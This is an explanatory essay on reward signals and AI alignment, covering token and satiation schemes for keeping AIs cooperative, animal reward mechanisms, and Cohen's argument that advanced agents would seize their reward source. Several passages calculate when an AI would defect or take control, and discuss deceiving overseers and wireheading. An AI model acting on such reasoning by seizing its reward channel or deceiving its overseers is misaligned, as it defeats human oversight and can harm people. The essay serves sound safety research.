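If an AI that cooperates has a 1% risk of losing each token when it falls due, it can expect 99% of the total value. If defecting carries a 2% risk of losing the next token, the AI can expect at most about 98% of the total, even if it then gets every later token for certain. This is because the next token makes up 0.99 of the total value and all later tokens together make up 0.01, which gives 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.980. A slightly better chance of receiving the next token is therefore worth more to the AI than permanent control of the tokens.

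The result depends on the steep decline in value. If the same total were split into 100 equal tokens, cooperating at a 1% risk per token would be worth 0.990. Defecting would be worth 0.98 × 0.01 for the next token plus 0.99 for all the others, or 0.9998, so the AI would defect. A steep schedule makes the AI impatient, so long-term schemes no longer attract it. It would also make the AI poorly suited to Byrnes's billion-dollar task, because a token due in a year, after many others, would be worth almost nothing.

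Bostrom's first objection to the scheme is that the AI may not trust its operator. He might change his mind, demand more than he first asked for, fail to recognise good work, or become unable to pay. If c is the risk of losing a token despite cooperating, and d is the risk of losing the next one by defecting, the AI is sure to cooperate when

c < 0.99 × d

If an operator fails to deliver a reward 5% of the time, they can rely on the AI to cooperate only if it sees more than a 5% risk in defecting. As an AI becomes more capable, it may see less risk in defecting, while the operator remains just as likely to forget or change their mind. Bostrom thinks the risk that the operator won't deliver the rewards could outweigh the risk of trying to seize them, even for an AI whose makers have tried to isolate it from the world.

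His other main objection is that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest, and tokens don't help them do that. A secure vault doesn't protect the keyholder's judgement either. Requiring several keyholders to agree would make it harder to sway the supplier, but Byrnes rates even that as only slightly better than a button on a wall. He also points out that researchers now rarely speak of "giving" an AI a final goal, since they train its goals into it and can't be sure of the result. The tokens would have to become desirable through experience, as a button press does.

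People might not even remain the only source of the reward numbers. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent code-breaker might recover the numbers from traces they left behind, guess how a computer generated them, or build better machines for breaking the cipher.

He also suggests that the scheme could be safer if the AI suspects it is living in a computer simulation whose makers reward good behaviour, though he calls this consideration esoteric. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can largely ignore this possibility, because it could make far more in the real world than in a simulation. An AI that wants only a few tokens could receive them just as well in a simulation, so it might cooperate even when it had the power to take over. This protection would depend on the AI's guesses about the simulation's hypothetical makers, and an operator can hardly check those guesses.

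The schedule has a further weakness if the AI wants anything besides tokens. After two tokens, it has 99.99% of all the utility that tokens can give. From then on, cooperating is better than defecting by only about a millionth of the original total. An AI that wants only tokens would still cooperate, however small the amounts become. But if it has even a faint interest in some other goal, that interest could outweigh the advantage of cooperating.

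### Satisfying preferences that cost little

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues for deliberately keeping some AIs close to satisfied. The proposal concerns wants that training has produced by accident, such as wanting a grader to give the AI's work a high score. Developers could easily provide that score without changing the AI that people use. Making the AI compete for it instead gives the AI a reason to cheat.

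The argument compares an AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more willing to obey a trainer who is watching it and controls all the food, but less willing if the trainer can't see it or if someone has spilled a bag of food nearby. A well-fed dog has less reason to wander off. Redwood Research thinks that some of the most important work people will want from AIs, such as AI safety research, is like the case of the unwatched dog, because people cannot check the work well and the AI may have other ways to get what it wants.

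Unlike Byrnes's plan, which depends on keeping the agent unsatisfied, this one depends on satisfying it. Developers first choose a target for how satisfied the AI should be, such as 0.99. They then look for a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap thing they could give it and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. They do this on real tasks and keep their promises throughout, because an AI that expects a trick won't reveal what it wants. Afterwards, they give the AI that reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They can add a small bonus for good work.

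The proposal comes with a threshold for when such an AI would try to take control. Let the best cheap outcome be worth 1 to the AI and the neutral outcome 0. The AI trusts the developers to pay with probability t, so cooperation is worth 0.99 × t, leaving aside any bonus. An attempt to take control that succeeds with probability p is worth at most p. The AI will therefore not make the attempt as long as

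p < 0.99 × t

If the AI is 95% sure of receiving its reward, it will cooperate unless it thinks a rebellion has more than a 94% chance of success. If it is only 50% sure, the threshold falls to just under 50%. An AI that fully trusted its developers but usually received a reward of only 0.3 for its work would have reason to rebel at any chance of success above 30%.

On the ward, the robot would get its pulse at the end of every shift unless the nurse had caught it doing something dangerous, so she would no longer need to judge how well each patient was. The robot would have less reason to deceive her about a patient's health, because it would get nearly all its pulses anyway. But the pulse would also no longer reward good care. The robot would look after its patients properly only if it had some other reason to, such as a concern for them that its wish for pulses had previously outweighed.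 Redwood Research hopes that many AIs will have better motives like this one, and sees satiation as a way to give those motives more influence, but satiation cannot create them.

The developer may also not be the only one who can supply the reward. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) notes that somebody else might offer an AI more of what it wants, or that an AI might act on a guess about who will have the power to reward it later. Redwood Research expects a satisfied AI to be harder for such rivals to win over. However, kind people might also give the AI what it wants unconditionally, and the developer's offer would then no longer motivate it.

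*A taxonomy of barriers* argues that developers might have a duty to do the same. If a want takes very little to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy it only in return for obedience. Byrnes feels a similar unease about the reward button, which reminds him of getting a person addicted to a drug and then offering it only for following orders. He is less sure that the comparison holds for an agent that could want the button pressed without suffering when it isn't. All three schemes rely on the threat of withholding the signal, which the supplier couldn't use if such a duty exists.

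Mallen tried the procedure for finding preferences that are cheap to satisfy on Claude 4.6 Opus, an Anthropic language model since superseded. He gave it a draft of the proposal and asked it to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. In return, it could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one run, it reluctantly chose the donation, while denying that it had lasting preferences of this kind. The offer in that run mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the alternative, whatever the model wanted, so the choice revealed little. In the other run, with the mistake corrected, the model declined both options.

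Two runs in which the purpose of the test was explained in advance can't show what the model wanted. A summary of its reasoning in the second run included a denial that it "secretly wants a number to go up", which Redwood Research takes as a hint that the model thought such a desire would be unwelcome. The promised donation may also have gone to the wrong charity. In the transcript, the model chose the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mallen reports giving the $55 to GiveDirectly. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but a model that later read the post would have some reason to doubt the next offer.

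Redwood Research admits substantial risks. The threshold applies only if all of the AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy. Suppose an AI's motives are 90% a wish for high scores and 10% an ambition for power. Once the wish for scores is satisfied, the ambition would determine nearly everything the AI does, although the AI would still be unusually afraid of getting caught. An AI might also overestimate its chances of success and rebel below the threshold. And an AI vastly more powerful than people could be confident of success whatever they offered it, so satiation can work only for a limited time.

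Satisfied AIs may also put in less effort. An AI that has failed a test nine times may keep trying because it wants the score, and might give up if the score is almost guaranteed. Some readers of drafts couldn't see why satisfied AIs would work less hard, while others thought they almost certainly would. Redwood Research suggests measuring the effect before using the method widely, and perhaps training the AI to work hard despite being satisfied. But that training might teach it to care about the bonus so much that the basic reward no longer satisfies it.

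Finally, satisfied AIs could make their makers complacent. Developers might dismiss a warning sign as another harmless quirk that a small reward will fix. They would also see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour, which they need to develop safety methods and to persuade others that a danger exists.

### Why an agent might doubt the promise

The formula for satiation multiplies everything the supplier offers by the agent's trust. An AI has unusual reasons to withhold that trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* lists more specific reasons. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. It may also be unable to tell an employee of the company from a customer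 pretending to be one, and no law prohibits people from defrauding it.

A supplier can sometimes make up for an agent's distrust by offering more, as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests for AIs with ambitious goals. Trust matters most with the agents that are easiest to satisfy, because a larger offer adds little for them. If such an agent thinks there is an even chance that the supplier will break his word, no offer can make cooperation worth more than half as much as getting everything it wants.

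Forethought suggests that an AI company could reserve a pair of markers for statements it wants its models to rely on. The company would promise never to deceive a model deliberately between those markers, with two exceptions. Pretraining data could contain false statements between the markers, and the company could test some models with false statements if it had trained them to expect this. Only a few authorised people could use the markers, and software would remove them from everyone else's messages. The company would log each use, publish quarterly reports and protect employees who exposed violations. It would also store the models it had deployed so it could later compensate any that had suffered from helping it.

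The policy would limit which experiments the company could run. Researchers may want to offer a model a false deal to learn how it behaves when it thinks the offer is real. A model that knows about such experiments has less reason to believe a real offer, even one between the markers, because the honesty policy itself might be part of the experiment. Forethought's draft would therefore prohibit most false offers to models that don't understand the policy. This would make real offers more credible, but researchers would learn less about those models.

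A supplier can also offer rewards that require less trust from the AI. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends payments that arrive soon, that the AI can verify and that nobody can take back. Money in an account does not qualify unless the AI can spend it at once, because an AI can't legally own property and people could empty the account. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) adds that AIs might not expect human courts to side with them against humans, even if the law let them sue.

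However, rewarding the agent promptly conflicts with checking carefully. The year's delay in Byrnes's example gives lawyers, accountants and the police time to find out how the agent made its billion dollars. A supplier who gives the reward on the day of the withdrawal must decide that day whether the agent earned the money honestly. He could give half the reward at once and half after the checks, which would halve both what he loses if the agent has cheated and what the agent loses if he breaks his promise.

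## How animals' reward signals track what they need

Animals' reward signals work well enough to keep species alive, even though animals depend on suppliers that make no promises. The signals therefore avoid the risk that a nurse may forget her promise or an AI may doubt it. A fixed mechanism in the body responds to a taste, touch or shape, and the response stands for something the mechanism doesn't measure, such as energy or safety. The target value is the animal's own need, whereas the care robot has to serve somebody else's. Experimenters can replace an animal's usual supplier with a fake and watch what the animal does.

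### Sweetness and sweeteners

Receptors on the tongue respond to sugar, and many mammals like the taste from birth. These animals need energy, which the tongue cannot measure, but sugar supplies it. In the wild, most sweetness comes from plants, which benefit from having sugar in their ripe fruit because animals that eat the fruit spread the seeds. Sweetness tracks energy there because the substance that triggers the signal is also the food. Saccharin fits the same receptor but supplies no usable energy, so it triggers the signal without meeting the need.

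In *A Role for Sweet Taste*, Swithers and Davidson (2008) tested how sweetness without calories affects rats. A sweet taste prepares the body for food before any nutrients arrive, for instance by raising its temperature. If that response depends partly on learning that sweetness predicts calories, then sweetness without calories should weaken it, much as the metronome lost its effect on Pavlov's dog once food stopped following the sound.

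In their first experiment, all the rats could eat as much ordinary chow as they liked. One group also got 30 grams of plain yogurt on three days a week and glucose-sweetened yogurt on three other days, so a sweet taste predicted about twice the calories. Another group got saccharin instead of glucose, so sweetness did not predict calories. A control group got only the glucose yogurt, on three days a week, and so got the same weekly yogurt calories as the saccharin group.

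After five weeks, the nine saccharin rats had gained more weight and carried more fat than the eight glucose rats or the ten controls, although their yogurt supplied about 104 kilocalories a week, against 162 for the glucose group. The saccharin rats ate slightly more in total (3,986 kilocalories over the five weeks, against 3,837), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment tested whether rats still compensated for sweet calories they had just eaten. After two weeks of yogurt and a night without food, the rats got a small helping of a rich chocolate drink, then their chow. The glucose group ate less chow than on a day without the drink, while the saccharin group ate about the same amount either way. In a third experiment, implanted transmitters showed that the chocolate drink raised body temperature less in six saccharin rats than in eight glucose rats.

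Experiments have not consistently reproduced the finding about weight. Rogers, Hogenkamp and colleagues (2015), in *Does low-energy sweetener consumption affect energy intake and body weight?*, reviewed 22 rat experiments with this kind of design. Rats on sweeteners gained more weight than rats on glucose in 14 of them, and in four others the effect depended on factors such as sex or diet. Rogers and colleagues call the effect robust in rats but ask for better control groups, because glucose itself might affect weight regardless of what the rats learn about sweetness.

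Boakes, Kendig and colleagues (2016), in *Sweetening yoghurt with glucose, but not with saccharin, promotes weight gain*, found that rats fed saccharin-sweetened yogurt gained no more weight than controls fed unsweetened yogurt, while rats fed glucose-sweetened yogurt ended up the heaviest. By contrast, Pinto, Foletto and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term intake of saccharin decreases post-absortive energy expenditure at rest*, found that saccharin rats gained more than sucrose rats over 17 weeks, 146 grams against 106, although both groups took in similar calories. At week 12, the saccharin rats were also using less energy at rest, about 180 kilocalories a day against 209.

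The disagreement may come from a rule about which rats to count. Swithers and Davidson left out any rat that ate less than 70% of its yogurt. Boakes and colleagues found that rats that ate more of the saccharin yogurt also gained more weight, so the rule could make saccharin look fattening by removing the lighter rats. It can't explain Pinto's result, though, because there the same rule removed two sucrose rats and no saccharin rats.

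Sweeteners don't seem to cause this harm in people. Rogers and colleagues pooled trials of four weeks to 40 months, and people who had sweeteners instead of sugar ended up about 1.35 kilograms lighter on average than people who had sugar. Two of the reviewers worked for the food companies Danone and Unilever, but the trials were randomised. The rats had also lived on a very limited diet, whereas people who use sweeteners still eat sugary food.

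The chocolate drink experiments are better evidence about the tie than the rats' weights are. They suggest that a signal can stay pleasant while losing its use as information. The rats in the saccharin group still ate nearly all their sweet yogurt, but sweetness no longer helped them regulate the rest of their diet.

### A later check in the gut

Taste alone doesn't explain why mice come to prefer sugar to a sweetener they first found about equally attractive. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice two bottles, one of glucose and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but within 48 hours they were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without working sweet receptors also switched to sugar, even though they couldn't taste the difference.

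Tan and colleagues traced this preference to a group of neurons in the brainstem. Sugar in the gut activates these neurons through the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brain, but the sweetener does not. When the experimenters silenced the neurons in six mice, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water but never came to prefer sugar to the sweetener. The liking for sweetness and the later preference for sugar therefore depend on separate mechanisms.

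A false reward is harder to trigger through the gut than through the tongue, because the substance has to get further into the body and fit a different sensor. But the gut, like the tongue, detects particular molecules rather than energy. Its sensor is a protein that carries glucose and a few similar molecules into the cells of the intestine. Tan and colleagues gave mice MDG, a form of glucose that the body can't use as fuel, and the mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, just as they had preferred real glucose. Fructose, which does supply energy, barely activated the glucose-sensing neurons and created no preference.

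| Substance | Sets off the gut signal | Supplies energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | Correct rejection |
| MDG | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Fructose | No | Yes | Miss |

A still later check seems to catch this error. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose in the stomach to flavours paired with MDG. Glucose in the vein from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but MDG did not. Each of these checks responds to something closer to usable energy than the one before. A substance that wrongly triggers the tongue's check will often fail to trigger the gut's or the liver's, so their errors are partly independent.

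The nerve pathways are less certain than the behaviour. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve's branches to the gut. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the vagus nerve responds to both sugar and sweeteners, so the brain may have to tell the two signals apart. The gut seems to detect other nutrients in a similar way. According to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, fat also drives consumption through a pathway from the gut to the brain.

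The mouse tastes a drink at once, but the gut's check comes later, so the mouse has to work out which bottle caused the gut signal. That is one reason the switch takes many hours of drinking. The care robot would face the same problem if the blood test that confirmed its pulses came the next morning.

Tan and colleagues also showed that someone with access to the mechanism can bypass every check. They gave eight mice a choice of cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter, and the mice took only 18% of their drink from the less sweet one. The experimenters had altered the mice's sugar-sensing neurons so that a drug would switch them on. When they added the drug to the less sweet drink, its share rose to 61%. The drug made almost no difference in ordinary mice. This was a kind of wireheading, carried out by the experimenters rather than by the mice themselves.

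### Salt and the state of the body

Sugar is nearly always useful to a wild animal, but how useful salt is depends on how much the body already has. An animal with a fixed rule about salt would either poison itself by always treating salt as good or die of a shortage by always treating it as bad.

Robinson and Berridge (2013) studied this in rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that came before sugar water.

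After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that set off the body's signals of a salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the salt lever slid out again, but without salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored a lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't made them keener on levers in general.

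The simplest version of temporal-difference learning, which stores a single number for each cue, can't produce this result. Suppose the lever's value has fallen to −1. In the new test the lever appears and nothing follows, so the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the value climbs towards 0. It can't rise above 0 until the rat has tasted the salt and liked it, but the rats wanted the lever the first time they saw it in their new state.

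Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's value each time the animal encounters it, by combining what the cue predicts with the body's current state. The lever still predicted salt, which had become valuable to the rats because their sodium was low. When their sodium returned to normal, some of their old dislike came back, even though they hadn't tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

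A designer can build this dependence into the reward function. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models a learner whose drive depends on how far its body is from balance, and outcomes that bring the body closer are rewarding. Suppose a mouthful of salt adds 1 unit. The reward is −1 for a rat that already has the right amount, because the salt moves it 1 unit away from balance, and +1 for a rat that is 3 units short, because it is then only 2 short.

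A signal like this discourages the rat from eating more salt than it needs, because once the rat has made up its shortage, the next mouthful brings a negative reward. The care robot's button has no such limit, since its thousandth pulse is as rewarding as its first. The robot's reward for bringing water could instead depend on how dehydrated the patient is. But fixed sensors in the rat's own body can detect its salt shortage, while the robot would have to learn of the patient's dehydration from a sensor or a nurse, and it might be able to influence either.

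The rats' brains must also have some way to combine a learned prediction with an inborn rule. Byrnes, in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, suggests that the learning part of the brain sends a prediction, roughly "salt is about to arrive", to a fixed circuit that detects whether the body needs salt. He contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

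Timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived within seconds of the lever's appearance, while the sugar water came only after the rat pressed the lever and walked over to drink. Byrnes thinks that such bodily predictions fade quickly when the outcome is more than a few steps away. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. If he is right, an inborn rule about need can correct an animal's desires when the outcome is close, but the animal has to learn from experience how to value the plans that lead to that outcome.

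### Caregivers

An infant's mother is the closest parallel in nature to the nurse with her handset. The mother decides when to supply food, warmth and touch, which the infant can't get anywhere else. She also has a stake in how the infant fares, because her genes survive through it. Psychologists long disagreed about which of these rewards makes the infant attached to her.

Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, doubted the common view in the 1950s that infants love whoever feeds them. On this view, hunger, thirst and pain were the basic drives, and a mother became a secondary reinforcer because she relieved them. Harlow pointed out that secondary reinforcers fade fairly quickly when the primary reward stops, while affection for a mother can last a lifetime.

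Harlow took eight newborn macaque monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial ones. The cloth mother was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The wire mother was bare mesh. Both were warm. Four infants could get milk only from the cloth mother, and the other four only from the wire mother. If food creates attachment, the infants that fed from the wire mother should have become attached to it.

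Over 165 days, both groups of infant monkeys spent far more time on the cloth mother than on the wire one, and those that got their milk from the wire mother became less interested in her as they grew. When a moving toy bear frightened the infants, they went to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, they clung to the cloth mother at first and then explored, returning to her now and then. Without her they often froze, crouched or screamed, and the wire mother didn't calm them.

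The attachment also lasted. After about five and a half months Harlow took the mothers away, and in tests over the next six months the infants still rushed to the cloth mother and clung to her. In some tests a clear plastic box covered her, and the infants soon settled down and explored from beside it, so they drew comfort from her without touching her. These results don't show that the attachment would survive without any reward, because most of the tests let the infants cling to her again.

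Harlow's experiment refutes the idea that feeding is the main source of attachment, but attachment could still grow out of some other simple reward. Soft contact may itself be a primary reinforcer, and an infant may come to value its mother's other features by associating them with that contact. Human social instincts may also start from cues as simple as touch.

The cloth mother was also a fake. To a newborn monkey in the wild, something soft and warm that it can cling to is almost certainly its mother, who will feed it, defend it and teach it how to live with other monkeys. Harlow supplied the softness without this care, and the infants became attached anyway. After watching two infants with their real mothers, he judged that they loved them no more than the other infants loved the cloth. But the cloth didn't give the infants everything a real mother would have. In later work, Harlow and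 his colleagues found that monkeys raised this way often couldn't mate normally as adults, and that many of the females who did have young neglected or attacked them.

### Imprinting and exaggerated cues

Some birds learn whom to follow within hours of hatching. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched greylag geese in an incubator and made sure he was the first moving thing they saw. The goslings followed him as they would have followed their mother. This learning, in which a brief early experience creates a lasting attachment, is called *imprinting*. It doesn't depend on food, and a very simple cue is enough because the first large thing that moves near a hatching gosling is nearly always its mother.

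Imprinting doesn't require a supplier who stays reliable for years, because the cue has to be right only during a short sensitive period. A stranger who turns up later has little influence, but an error made during that period can also last. Later researchers found that imprinting is less permanent than Lorenz thought, and that newly hatched chicks already tend to prefer objects with a head and neck like a hen's. This inborn preference makes a chick less likely to attach itself to the wrong object, such as a boot.

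Harlow's monkeys had a longer period in which to learn. Four infants had no artificial mother until they were 250 days old, when they got one made of cloth and one made of wire. They screamed and kept away, and Harlow thought it was too late for them to learn. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as long as infants that had had one from birth.

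Another of Harlow's infant monkeys had a surrogate mother with a plain wooden ball for a head, because the infant was born a month early and nobody had made a face yet. After 180 days Harlow moved it in with two cloth mothers that had painted faces. The infant turned both heads around so that it saw only the blank backs, and did so again whenever the experimenters turned them forward. Later it pulled the heads off. It had learned to want a blank face, which its first mother had by accident and which the people who made her considered a defect.

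Inborn cues have a different weakness. An animal can respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue, called a *supernormal stimulus*, than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to get food, but the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Some ground-nesting birds will leave their own eggs and try to sit on an artificial one that is far too large for them.

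Such a preference can arise because natural selection acts only on the choices that animals actually face. If the larger eggs in a nest tend to be healthier, a bird benefits from favouring the larger of any two. These birds never laid eggs the size of a football, so a preference for one did no harm until a biologist put one in a nest. The cars that blocked the slip road exploited the same kind of gap.

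Other animals also exploit these gaps. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, and the foster parents bring it as much food as they would bring a brood. The warblers' rule for deciding how hard to work works well as long as only their own young can trigger it, but when a cuckoo can trigger it too, the call is no longer tied to the warblers' own offspring.

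### What carries over to designed agents

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of reward signals, using artificial creatures in a world of food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and could learn, and another that rated situations as good or bad. The creature inherited the rating network and could not change it. If that network happened to rate being near predators as good, the creature learned to approach them and got eaten. Over many generations, the remaining rating networks were those whose ratings had helped creatures survive.

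Real animals also depend on inherited judgements, and often they couldn't learn what to value within one lifetime, even in principle. The harm from a bad mating choice may appear only in the health of the grandchildren, by which time many animals are dead. The inborn preference has to be roughly right before the animal acts on it, and only selection over generations can produce such a preference.

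A sceptic has a strong reply to anyone reassured by how well animals' reward signals work. Evolution has had more than 500 million years since the first complex brains to correct these signals, and it did so through the deaths of countless animals whose signals misled them. Today's animals descend from the survivors, so they show that a simple signal can track a need after many corrections, but not that a designer's first attempt would. A West African plant, for example, makes brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet but supplies almost no energy. Gorillas, which live in the same forests, have mutations in their sweet receptor that probably keep them from tasting it, and these mutations may be one such correction.

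But the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem is, because evolution has no method except trial and error, even for easy problems. An engineer can foresee some mistakes, test a signal in simulation and add a second check before anyone gets hurt. Some features of animals might be worth copying, such as later checks that respond to something closer to the target and rewards that stop once the agent has met the need. Animals also have many separate signals, such as those for salt, warmth and touch, so a fake in one area doesn't mislead them in all the others.

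Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879, far too recently for natural selection to have changed much about how people respond to it. People were clever enough to separate sweetness from calories, and eventually they had reason to want fewer calories. A designed agent that could find its own ways to trigger its reward signal, without getting what the signal is meant to track, would change its circumstances faster than a slow process could correct the signal.

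Designers could try to copy evolution by generating many reward functions and keeping the ones that produce good agents. Evolution needs no judge, because animals with poor reward signals leave fewer descendants. Robots that neglect their patients would not die out on their own, so a person would have to decide which robots had served their patients well, and a robot that could fool that person would also be selected.

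## What the learner comes to want

A robot that passes every test of its care could still want the reward pulse or the nurse's approval rather than its patients' wellbeing. In training, all three occur within a few minutes of each other, so the rewards are consistent with the robot wanting any of them.

In unusual situations, the three goals lead to different actions. Suppose a patient is hiding severe pain, and the nurse has left her handset on a trolley down the corridor. The robot has time for one errand before the nurse's round. It could fetch a doctor to treat the pain, but this will annoy the nurse, who sees no need for one. It could straighten the bed and comb the patient's hair, which will please the nurse, but she won't have the handset to press its button. Or the robot could go to the trolley and press the button.

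| What the robot does | Patient is well | Nurse approves | Pulse arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Tidies up the patient | No | Yes | No |
| Presses the button itself | No | No | Yes |

Each action achieves only one of these results, so the robot's choice shows which it wants most. Its training doesn't determine that choice. If three explanations all predicted every past pulse perfectly, a thousand more such pulses would not change their relative odds.

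The nurse's mistakes are evidence that pulses follow her opinion rather than patients' wellbeing, which is what the designer meant the robot to learn about. Suppose the robot can read her opinion from her face, and she misjudges 5 patients out of 100. If pulses follow her opinion, the probability of all 100 outcomes is 1. If pulses follow wellbeing with a 5% rate of random error, the probability is 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 400 million. The evidence therefore favours her opinion by a factor of about 400 million.

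This calculation is about what the robot believes. The robot might believe that its pulses depend on the nurse's opinion and still care about patients, just as a doctor can know that her salary comes from the payroll office and still care about hers. Researchers disagree about how closely an agent's wants would follow its beliefs about reward.

### An argument that advanced agents would seize the reward

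*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of whatever delivers its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is never wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on a supplier's errors. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

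The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has blocked the camera's view. But if the agent holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera and gets a reward of 1 while the box shows something lower, it has refuted the distal model. From then on, the surest way to get reward is to control what the camera records.

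The argument has six premises, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what scores points.

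A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* objects that an agent can have a hypothesis about reward without wanting reward. A monk may suspect that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but refuse it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Cohen answers that an agent that works out what brings reward and then does it will behave like a reward maximiser, whatever its deeper motives. This is a good answer for the video games, where the agent has no other guide to success, but it is less convincing for the monk, who already has goals and doesn't treat pleasure as evidence about them.

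The agent must also weigh the expected gain from learning more against the reward it would lose, and act accordingly. Suppose that holding up the paper loses it 1 unit of reward, and that it gives the proximal model only a 1% chance of being right. If that model is right, controlling the camera's view will bring in an extra 0.05 units per step, or 50,000 units over a million steps. The expected gain is 1% of that, or 500 units, which far exceeds the 1 unit lost. But designers can build agents that don't reason this way. Cohen designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts and so avoids anything very new. Developers can also keep an agent close to imitating people, but Cohen expects this to become much less useful once agents surpass people.

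The argument also requires that the agent not start out with a strong bias against the proximal model. A program that has seen only chess boards probably would have one, because "winning at chess brings reward" is a far simpler idea than "a computer on Earth is simulating chess, and reward comes from the memory cell that records the result". Cohen accepts this exception but replies that an agent doing useful work in the wider economy has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

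Next, the reward the agent gives up to run the experiment has to be small compared with what it expects to gain. This isn't true for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future. Over 100 steps, controlling the camera would gain it 5 units, and 1% of that is 0.05, much less than the 1 unit it gives up. An agent that stops learning after training can't benefit from the experiment at all. Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning.

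The agent must also be able to take control. Cohen assumes that an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve a given feat, unless someone can find a theoretical argument that it can't. He has described a set-up that might provide such an argument. The person who gives the rewards sits in a sealed room with the agent, the agent cares only about rewards it gets before she leaves, and the session ends immediately if anything threatens the seal. The agent could still flatter her, but it would gain nothing from a plan that took effect after she left. Cohen doubts that many developers would make the effort to set this up.

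The last premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it can win. Here the game is a contest with people over resources. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that other AIs guarding the reward on people's behalf would side with the advanced agent, for much the same reason that Byrnes expects his two debating copies to work together. This applies only to guards that satisfy the earlier premises. A myopic guard, for example, would place little value on a promise of reward in later years.

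Cohen thinks that once the agent controlled the camera, it would keep putting more energy into defences, because it could always cut the risk of an interruption further, say from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen grants most of the objections to the premises, which identify kinds of agent the argument doesn't apply to, but he worries that somebody will build a kind it does apply to. Even on deliberately optimistic assumptions, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who make no effort to avoid the premises will happen to break at least one.

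### Whether reward is what agents pursue

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a sensory reward is not a reliable "ground truth" about whether an AI is aligned, because an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give the reward. He thinks any learner would face this difficulty because it comes from the world. Nobody knows how to score webcam images so that a high score guarantees that people are safe.

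Human judges add to the problem because their errors follow patterns, as when the nurse fails to notice hidden pain. An AI that learned to predict her approval perfectly, and then pursued it as hard as it could, would seek out the cases she gets wrong.

Yudkowsky also doubts that training gives an agent the goal it rewards. Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for how well they reproduced, yet their descendants invented contraception. In his view, an agent that pursues the reward signal has a reason to seize control of it, and if the agent pursues something else, nobody knows how to choose what that will be.

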